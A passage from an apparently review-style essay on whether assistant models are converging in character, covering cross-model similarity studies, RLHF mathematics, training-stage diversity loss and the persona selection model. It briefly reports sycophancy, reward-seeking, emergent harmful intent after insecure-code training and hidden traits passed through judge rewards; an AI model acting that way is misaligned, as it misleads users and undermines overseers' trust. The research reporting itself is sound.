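| Feature | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether it uses a list | −40% |
| Number of paragraphs for its length | −22% |
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | −10% |
| Exact wording | +1% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Length | +32% |
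| Range of vocabulary | +78% |
| Stock opening | +85% |
| Stock closing | +169% |

The largest percentages may reflect a change at only one or two companies. Five models make ten pairs. If none of the models used a stock closing in 2024 and one always used it in 2026, four of the ten pairs would differ, and the average distance would rise from 0 to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the changes would hold with a different selection of prompts, but not of models. With one model per family each year, the figures can't establish a general trend among companies.

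Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models also changed in size and design from year to year. They chose models of similar size where they could.

### How both trends can be right

Two models' answers can become more similar in general meaning even as their details become less similar. Suppose two models explain how to improve a small café. In 2024, one writes only about the menu and the other only about staff. In 2026, both cover the menu, staff and prices, but they recommend different dishes, working hours and discounts. Embeddings of the whole answers could become more similar because the topics now match, while a comparison of individual sentences could find less in common.

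Growing differences in length can have a similar effect. The sentence measure finds the closest match in answer B for each sentence in answer A and averages the similarities to get $P$. It then does the same from B to A to get $R$, and combines them:

$$\text{match} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If A is short and B contains every sentence of A, $P$ is 1. If half of B is extra material whose sentences have a similarity of only 0.4 to anything in A, $R$ is 0.7. The match is then about 0.82, even though the answers never disagree. Some of the 10% rise in sentence distance could therefore come from models' answers differing more in length. Embedding similarity would largely miss this change because it is almost unrelated to how close two answers are in length.

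The two studies also tested different models. About half the models in Patel and colleagues' sample were closed commercial ones, while the trends in wording and manner come only from small open models. Large commercial models could be converging in manner as well as meaning without either study detecting it.

Measures of layout and conversational habits are the most relevant to the claim about a shared character, while vocabulary and overall meaning reveal less about it. Models have become more alike in when they use lists, which fits the complaint that they are all orderly. Their stock openings and closings, which affect how agreeable or eager a model seems, have become less alike. Even these measures are rough, because the program counts "Sure!" and "That's a great question" as the same thing.

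### A common change in style

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026), which includes more commercial models, found a change across companies. It compares texts that six models produced in 2024, on subjects such as climate change and health misinformation, with responses to the same prompts from six more recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rudnicka and Juzek counted the 150 most frequent words in the texts on health misinformation and looked for the main ways their use varied. The largest source of variation, 37.6% of the total, separated the newer group from the older one almost perfectly. The one exception, Mistral Nemo, was in the newer group but had come out in mid-2024, so it also fits the pattern of change over time.

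The older models wrote formally, with many words like "individuals", "significant" and "promoting". The newer ones used more words like "because", "truth", "real" and "not", and tended to argue more directly. When several companies' models change in the same direction, the change probably has a common influence, such as similar training methods, newer web text or imitation of rivals. The common shift doesn't show that the models became more alike, since they could all move in one direction and stay as far apart as before.

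Large differences remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a contraction such as "don't" or "it's" about once every 33 words, four times the rate of the next model, while GPT-5.4 Mini used one about every 800 words. Haiku also began 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The difference in disclaimers is closer to a difference in character than the one in contractions, because a disclaimer displays caution.

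Rudnicka and Juzek also compared the models with people, using opinion posts from Reddit and news reports from Reuters. People generally varied more than models, both between texts and between writers. This supports the idea that models are alike by human standards, but the people were writing on other subjects for other purposes, which could account for some of the extra variety.

### One-word answers and sycophancy over time

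Comparing one-word answers avoids the problems with embeddings and length. Parikh scored each model in his census by how rare its answers were among the other models' answers. A score one point lower means a model's answers were, on average, twice as common. He then followed 58 models from six companies in order of release.

The newer models tended to give more common answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and score, but some of these comparisons were between models of different sizes. Gemini's score, for example, fell from 2.11 for 2.5 Pro, a large model, to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, a small, fast one. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large only with large, the overall correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

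GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of any model (1.00), but some later ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), moved away again. Convergence is therefore not inevitable, even for these simple choices.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared the conduct of an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The models read short passages with a blank and chose one of five ways to fill it, ranging from no sign of a fault to a strong sign. The faults included deferring to authority, flattering the user and presenting weak arguments as equal to strong ones. The newer model scored lower for these faults in 26 of 30 comparisons.

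The 26 out of 30 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the scales measure forms of sycophancy and all the comparisons come from four pairs of models. If each pair were equally likely to move either way, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight. It is still relevant because sycophancy is part of what people mean by an agreeable character, and all four companies appear to have reduced it.

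Scores fell everywhere, but companies still differed. Across 14 scales, Anthropic's models showed the fewest faults on average and Meta's the most, though one small Llama model accounted for much of Meta's result. On overconfidence, the averages for five companies ranged only from 1.85 to 1.98 on the five-point scale. Companies' models may therefore be converging on some traits while still differing on others.

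### Other changes that come with newer models

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. For example, they often reason privately before they answer, which can affect how conventional their answers are. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Their average score was 2.10 with reasoning off and 1.54 in their usual setting, where 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers. Some of the apparent convergence over time could therefore come from the reasoning setting rather than from fine-tuning. This can't explain the trends that Qiu and colleagues found, because they turned reasoning off wherever a model allowed it.

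Models have also become more capable, which may itself make them more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Making similar mistakes is different from having a similar manner, but better models might also give similar advice because they have all learned what good advice looks like.

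A comparison of old and new models can also be a comparison of training stages. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026). The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and word types than models from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing hardly changed. But the older models were base models and the newer ones were assistants, and each kind received prompts suited to it. The loss of variety could therefore come from fine-tuning, the prompts or something else that changed between the generations. Comparing checkpoints of one model before and after each stage of training avoids most of these problems.

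## Testing whether preference training makes models alike

Preference training is the most obvious possible cause of a shared assistant character. It directly affects manner, because a rater comparing two correct answers has little besides tone, layout and length to judge them on. It also comes near the end of training, so later stages have less chance to undo its effects. Raters at different companies probably share many tastes, since most people like being agreed with and find a tidy answer easier to use than a rambling one. Training every model to satisfy those tastes could well make the models alike.

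The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues this from examples. Mode collapse is a model's loss of variety as it settles on its most likely answers. The essay treats it as a side effect of methods like RLHF that goes beyond the assistant manner developers wanted. For instance, some models refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. A company is unlikely to have chosen that policy, so the habit looks like a by-product of what raters liked. However, the essay also attributes mode collapse to instruction tuning, a form of SFT, so its examples don't isolate the effect of preference training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes training as concentrating probability on a narrow set of preferred answers.

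Mode collapse happens within one model, though, so ten companies' models could each collapse onto a different answer. Preference training makes models alike only if it pushes them towards the same answers. The mathematics of RLHF shows when to expect this.

### What RLHF optimizes

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

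Here $y$ is an answer and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for it, so the first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage, usually the SFT checkpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer.

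With the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / $\beta$). $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators for all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

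$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

Training can't change the first part, and the second part is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose a user shows two companies' models a bad poem. Each model can reply gently or bluntly. Model A starts out replying gently 60% of the time and model B 30%. Both companies give the gentle reply a reward of 1 and the blunt one 0. At $\beta = 1$, A's weights become $0.6 \times 2.72 = 1.63$ for gentle and 0.4 for blunt, so its new probability of a gentle reply is $1.63/2.03$, or 0.80. The same calculation gives the other rows.

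| | A's chance of a gentle reply | B's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Same reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Same reward, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| B rewards bluntness instead, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Strong optimization (a low $\beta$) makes the models nearly identical when the rewards agree and nearly opposite when they don't.

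Even when the rewards agree, training can move models further apart before it brings them closer. RLHF multiplies both models' odds of a gentle reply by the same factor, so A's odds stay 3.5 times as high as B's. The gap in probability closes only because probabilities can't go above 1. If the gentle reply had started out rare, at 5% for A and 1% for B, the same reward at $\beta = 0.25$ would have raised those figures to 74% and 36%, widening the gap from 0.04 to 0.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, both would be above 99%.

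### Whether companies' rewards agree

Different companies' rewards need only agree on which answer is better, because strong optimization exaggerates small preferences. Reward models usually learn scores that match how often people choose one answer over another:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means people choose the first answer 73% of the time. In the example, that moderate preference was enough to make A gentle 99% of the time. If B's raters had preferred the gentle reply only 55% of the time, that reply's lead would have been 0.2 points. At $\beta = 0.05$, a value some researchers use, B would still have become gentle 96% of the time.

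People's liking for familiar text is one reason why rewards might agree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling* (a different team from the one that tested conflicting values), point to research in psychology showing that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people have rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely each answer was according to a base model. They modelled the reward as

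$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias towards likely text. An $\alpha$ of 0 would mean no bias. They estimated it at 0.57 using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5, with an uncertainty of 0.07 for each.

This is good evidence that raters favour conventional answers, though it may overstate how much they value familiarity for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more likely. The estimates also use average likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word), so they can't be used directly in a formula for whole answers.

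Zhang and colleagues then put the biased reward into the RLHF optimum, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, preference training raises the model's old probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $\gamma$ is 3, so a 60/40 split becomes 77/23.

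That explains why one model's replies might narrow, but not why two models would become alike. Under this formula, the reply each model already gives more often becomes even more common. If the gentle and blunt replies were equally useful, model A would go from 60% gentle to 77%, while model B would go from 30% to 7%. The gap would grow from 30 to 70 percentage points.

For the bias to make models alike, raters at both companies must find the same answers familiar, whichever model wrote them. Suppose people everywhere find the gentle reply more familiar, by 60 to 40. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, A again ends up at 77%, but B rises to 49%, and the gap falls slightly to 0.28. At $\beta = 0.05$, the gap falls to 0.03. The HelpSteer result gives some support to this version, because the same people's choices favoured text that was likely under base models from two different companies.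 But if those base models' probabilities are already similar, some of the likeness comes from pretraining, and preference training only strengthens it.

Different companies' rewards could also agree because the companies use the same model as a judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores alone can pass its hidden traits to the model being trained.

Without a common source of rewards, models can end up very different even when everything else is the same. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The resulting personas included one that claimed human-like feelings, one that professed love for the universe and one that talked like a loyal party member.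 Zhong calls this a toy project, and some of the models produced nonsense. No company would train an assistant this way, but the experiment shows that reinforcement learning by itself doesn't lead to one particular character.

### Which traits spread during training

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. On the way there, common behaviours have an advantage over rare ones. If $p$ is the probability of a behaviour and $\Delta r$ is how much more reward it earns than the alternative, the formula gives

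$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p(1-p)\,\Delta r$$

As optimization gets stronger, a behaviour the model shows 30% of the time initially grows about 21 times as fast as one it shows 1% of the time. A useful behaviour that starts very rare may hardly spread before training ends. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this "rich-get-richer" pattern in a simplified model of training. If two companies start from models with different habits, the same rewards could strengthen different habits in each.

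Varied training may work against this. *Physics of RL* uses another simplified model to study reward-seeking, where a model reasons about how to get a high score. Training on more kinds of task could make that behaviour dominant even if it started out rare. The same might be true of any habit that earns reward across many tasks, plausibly including an orderly, step-by-step manner. Companies that train on a wide range of tasks could then end up with models that share this manner, even if the models started out different. That is speculation, but researchers are starting to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. It focuses mainly on harmful traits, but measuring the pressures on mildness or tidiness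 at two companies would show whether their training pushes those traits in the same direction.

Training may also change little inside the models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed models slightly and gradually, mostly in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features reproduced about 80% of the improvement from training, which suggests that the training mainly brought out abilities the models already had. This result concerns performance rather than character, but formatting is a large part of what makes answers seem alike to people.

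### How much variety each stage removes

Early experiments supported the claim that RLHF makes outputs more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more similar in wording and in their embeddings, though they contradicted each other about as often as before.

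RLHF also made summaries of *different* posts slightly more alike. This effect was smaller but more relevant to character, because it suggests a manner that stays the same across topics. To test whether the reward model's scoring was enough to cause it, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, measured by wording and embedding distance. Training on the rewards must therefore have contributed to the similarity in a way that selection alone did not.

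Two of their other results fit the theory less well. On general instructions, the task most like a chat assistant's work, initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, don't work well on long answers. They also raised $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which should have preserved more of that model's variety, but variety fell further. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which rewards push a model better than it predicts how much variety survives a real training run.

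*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters, each pair having one model with preference training and one without. In one test, each model played 150 different people, and each simulated person twice named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. If those people really differed, two answers from one person would be closer together than answers from two people. Real people scored 15.8 on a measure of this difference, and every model scored far lower. The models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower on average than those without, although the Gemma pair was a partial exception. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because some pairs share only a base model and may have had different SFT examples.

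Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, looked at manner more directly by comparing seven base models with their finished versions. They describe a base model as a mixture of many possible speakers, and post-training as an attempt to produce one consistent voice. When the models had to write a person's next message in a conversation, real people's messages were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own messages, but much less predictable to the finished models than their own. This supports the idea that post-training gives each model a single voice, but it doesn't show whether different models get the same voice, or whether SFT or preference training is responsible.

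Separating the effects of the training stages requires checkpoints from a single model. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems. The average embedding distance between continuations fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is a broader study of 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers published three lines of training from the same base model. The Think line trains the model to reason at length before answering, the Instruct line trains it to answer directly, and the RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, code and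 contested questions.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety, measured by embedding distance, was lost at each stage. The last column shows the share of the variety remaining after SFT that DPO removed.

| Model | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO | DPO loss as a share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Tülu 3 70B (poems only) | 54% | 22% | 48% |

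SFT removed more variety than DPO in all three cases, which is evidence that preference training is not the main cause of narrowing. But SFT also started with more variety. In OLMo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, DPO cut the remaining variety by nearly as large a proportion as SFT had cut the original. In the Think line, SFT had left little for DPO to remove.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines mainly to their training examples. The Think line's SFT examples came from just two other models, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. However, Instruct's SFT started from a Think model that had already been through SFT, which complicates the comparison. Instruct's 38% loss therefore reflects a 62% loss followed by a partial recovery.

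That recovery shows that SFT can also add variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that whether SFT narrows or widens the range of a model's answers depends on the model and the data. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Over the course of post-training, OLMo 3 Think's stories became more similar to each other, but their wording became more varied. The embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

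The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model much less varied. But their rewards weren't based on people's preferences about manner, and some concerned only mathematics or code. On creative writing, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the finished Think and Instruct models' stories. The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied because their training hardly changed how they write stories, and a reward for good stories might have made them less varied.

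Some of the lost variety consisted only of different mistakes. Much of the base model's variety on a set of short programming problems was of this kind, so only 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct programs alone. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% of the loss remained. Questions about values don't have correct answers in the same way, and a loss of variety on them is more relevant to character. The Think line lost 78% of its variety on a set of conversations about contested topics.

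The lost variety may also be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 for five poems at once, with a probability for each, instead of one poem at a time. Variety was then about 30% at every stage after pretraining, nearly three times the level for single-poem requests after DPO. Preference training had changed which poem the model wrote by default, but it could still write many others. A default manner could work the same way, with other voices available on request.

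### Whether different models move closer together

All these figures describe the range of a single model's answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* provides the best evidence on the distance between models at each stage, comparing checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The models also became more alike in wording and in sentence-by-sentence content. The effect of SFT itself is unknown because the base models needed worked examples in the prompt to produce answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the later checkpoints.

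DPO reduced the distance by almost a third, as the case against preference training predicts. But the distance also falls when each model becomes more repetitive, which could explain both this drop and the convergence over time that Patel and colleagues found.

The other checkpoint studies suggest that this could explain most of the fall. Karouzos and colleagues found an average distance of 0.32 between the OLMo 3 base model's own answers, so the Instruct line's 23% loss at DPO is about 0.07. Tülu 3's poems moved closer together by 0.10 at the same stage. If both models narrowed by about these amounts and their typical answers didn't move, the distance between the two models' answers would fall by about 0.09, close to the observed 0.08. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different prompts and embedding models, and the checkpoints may differ in size. Still, there may be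 little convergence left to explain after accounting for each model's own narrowing.

Parikh's one-word census fits this reading, at least for simple choices. DPO raised OLMo 3.1's share of the most common answers by only 4 percentage points and slightly lowered Tülu 3's. If preference training pulled both models towards the same favourites, both shares should have risen clearly.

The two models are also more likely to converge than models from separate developers. They start from different base models, but the Allen Institute for AI designed the post-training for both and probably rewarded similar things in each. The RLHF formula predicts that models will become alike under that condition. A fall in distance between these two would therefore be only weak evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because each company has its own raters, written principles and commercial aims.

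Even here, preference training and RLVR made the two models more alike in what they told users, but not in every aspect of style. Many of their differences in layout and conversational habits had become pronounced during SFT. By the end of RLVR, the models used lists at more similar rates, but they differed more than they had after SFT in whether they used headings, opened with a pleasantry or closed with an offer of more help.

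## Testing whether the likeness comes from pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from what a model learned in pretraining. OLMo 3.1's base model already ranked the common one-word answer first in most categories, and the RLHF formula multiplies probabilities the model already has. If every company's base model leans towards the same patient, tidy helper, fine-tuning may bring that character out rather than create it.

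However, a base model that can imitate such a helper may not tend to do so, and two companies' base models may tend to imitate different helpers. Pretraining would explain why the finished assistants are alike only if their base models tended to imitate the same one.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of this view and credits earlier writers for the main idea. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to predict how each speaker would behave. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it.

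The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence. A base model starts with many possibilities for what the assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Training it to give a particular answer makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{character})$$

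Suppose an assistant's character can only be that of a patient tutor or a brusque expert. Company A's base model gives the two equal chances, while company B's gives the tutor a 20% chance. Both companies train on thorough, step-by-step answers. None of these answers is about patience, but the tutor is twice as likely as the expert to write each one. Each independent example therefore doubles the odds of the tutor, and after ten examples the odds are 1,024 to 1 for A and 256 to 1 for B, so both assistants are almost certain to be patient.

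Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain some strange experimental results. A model trained to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. In each case, a writer who does the first thing is more likely to do the second. Training on ordinary helpful answers could likewise make models calm, tidy and mild, even if the companies training them never chose those traits.

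### What the theory predicts about different companies

Marks and colleagues don't apply their theory to likeness between companies, and its prediction depends on how the companies train their models. In the example, B's assistant would have become the brusque expert if B had trained on short answers that the expert was twice as likely to write. The RLHF formula has the same structure, with the reward in place of the evidence, so both accounts imply that similar starting points and similar training produce similar assistants.

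The theory doesn't specify how many kinds of helpful character pretraining makes available, or which one a company will get. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, says the changes from post-training are "roughly within the space of existing personas", which presumably includes drill sergeants and stand-up comedians as well as tutors. Marks and colleagues also describe Anthropic's constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new type of AI character, which assumes that a company has some choice of character.

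The theory also allows the assistant's persona to vary, because training leaves a range of possible assistants and the conversation so far can make some of them more likely. Two companies' models could therefore resemble each other when helping with code but differ when comforting someone.

It is also unclear how much post-training adds to what the base model has learned. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the features found in a model were specific to its post-trained version. But they also report a clear change in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model gave the result leading to the dice problem a probability of 88%, and the other result 1%. Across 50 variations, the post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the result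 that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%. Pretraining may have taught the model what a decent character would want, but that preference affected its predictions here only after post-training.

### Similar answers after supervised fine-tuning

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* by Fortier, Chen and West (2026) is the most direct test of whether shared ideas come from pretraining. They began with four open models whose developers had published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Each checkpoint answered each of the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The table shows the average embedding similarity between a checkpoint's own answers to the same prompt.

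| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still did so at later stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers had converged before preference training began.

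That description is fair for OLMo but less so for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of about 0.70 even when they expressed different ideas. Tülu's answers were barely above that level after SFT, and most of the rise in similarity came with DPO. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from other models and fewer prompts. These scores also measure repetition within a model, not likeness between OLMo and Tülu.

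### Teaching a base model the form of a metaphor

SFT might create a model's favourite answers or merely expose them. To find out which, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 950 general examples from LIMA, a small public set of instructions and answers that includes no requests for metaphors. They also added 30 metaphors written by Claude, all in the form "[topic] is a [image]". They kept the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) out of these metaphors, along with any images likely to influence the results.

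The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one image was clearly the most common: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers about hope varied more, and the most common image was a compass. On average, the most common image for a topic made up 39% of the answers. Another version, trained to write "Like a river, time is…" instead, showed similar but weaker tendencies. Since the training examples taught only the form, these tendencies very probably came from pretraining.

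Fortier and colleagues then tested how easily they could change the images. They trained four more versions of the model, each with one extra metaphor per topic. The extra metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic in the first version, its second most common in the second, its sixth most common in the third, and an unlikely food in the fourth, such as a sandwich for time or a piece of sushi for doubt.

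One example strengthened a favourite answer, which then made up 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. The sixth choices reached only 1% to 12%, and the model didn't learn the foods at all. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the example about time, the model learned to call time a sandwich, but only after five to seven copies.

They conclude that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. The result with the repeated sandwich shows that this is too strong. All these results could be explained by training that multiplies each image's odds by the same amount, with some images starting out much rarer than others. When Fortier and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters rather than a small add-on, one extra example raised the river's frequency from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about 7. The same increase in odds would take an image from 1% to about 7%.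 An image that started at one in 10,000 would reach only 0.07%, too rare to expect in 100 answers. But if each further copy of the example had the same effect, five copies would take that image to about 63%.

This matters for character because companies teach an assistant's manner with more than one example in a thousand. If every example answer is courteous and orderly, the model is trained on that manner many thousands of times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about habits models pick up by accident than about a character a company trains on purpose.

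Unlikely examples in the fine-tuning data can evidently weaken a preference from pretraining even when the model doesn't adopt them. In the version that trained all the parameters, adding a metaphor that called nostalgia a cupcake cut the share of photograph metaphors from 79% to 32%, although the model never used the cupcake.

### Asking base models directly

Fortier and colleagues also looked for favourites in three base models that they hadn't fine-tuned: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They gave each model three versions of an unfinished metaphor to complete: a plain one ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is…"), one that followed three well-known metaphors, and one that began with "Sure! Happy to help."

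The plain version generally produced the most varied answers, comparing time to things like a worm and a rubber band. The cheerful opening produced the most uniform ones. These were the favourite images after that opening:

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
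| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models preferred a shadow as an image for doubt and a bridge for language, and their images for hope all involved light. This is evidence that models from three developers resemble each other before any post-training. For time and nostalgia, though, when one model had a strong preference, the others often didn't share it.

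The three well-known metaphors also made the answers more uniform, but that result is harder to interpret because showing a model clichés encourages it to give another one. When Fortier and colleagues used a different set of common metaphors, the river and the thief made up 99% of the answers about time. After three less conventional metaphors, such as comparisons to a library or a kettle, those two images made up only 29%. Examples about nature shifted the answers towards seeds, mist and fog.

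"Sure! Happy to help" avoids this problem because it doesn't contain a metaphor. But it sounds like a chatbot, so the base models may have been imitating chatbot text in their pretraining data.

Post-training also changed the top images. After Fortier and colleagues taught Llama the form of a metaphor, its top images for nostalgia, language and hope all differed from those in the table. The top image for time in OLMo's base model was a thief, but all twelve sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR call time a river. If those samples are typical, post-training moved OLMo to the top image in other companies' models. The change could also come partly from the prompt, since the finished models received a direct request.

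Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model learns several strong associations for each topic, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one appears. If each company's base model could as easily produce a river as a thief, the companies' choice of post-training examples could determine whether their assistants agree.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, attributing the loss of variety in a model's answers to post-training rather than pretraining. It gave 200 questions to the base and finished versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each, and grouped the answers by the word pairs they shared. The base model's ten answers to a question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the finished model's into 3.58.

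The two results are compatible. Post-training clearly made Qwen's default answers more uniform, as it did for the models with published checkpoints, but that doesn't show where the remaining answers came from. Counting shared word pairs also treats paraphrases of one idea as different answers, so the base model's ideas may be less varied than they appear. Fortier and colleagues can show that a base model has favourite answers, but not that it would give them by default.

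### Mapping the personas inside a model

Metaphors reveal little about character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied character more directly by looking inside three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how each model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text, changed when it played different roles.

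They used Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard. Each role came with five instructions, and the model being tested answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A model judge then selected the answers that played the role well enough. They averaged the tested model's activations over those answers to get a list of numbers called a role vector. Some roles had two, one for answers that fully adopted the role and one for answers in which the model still presented itself as an AI.

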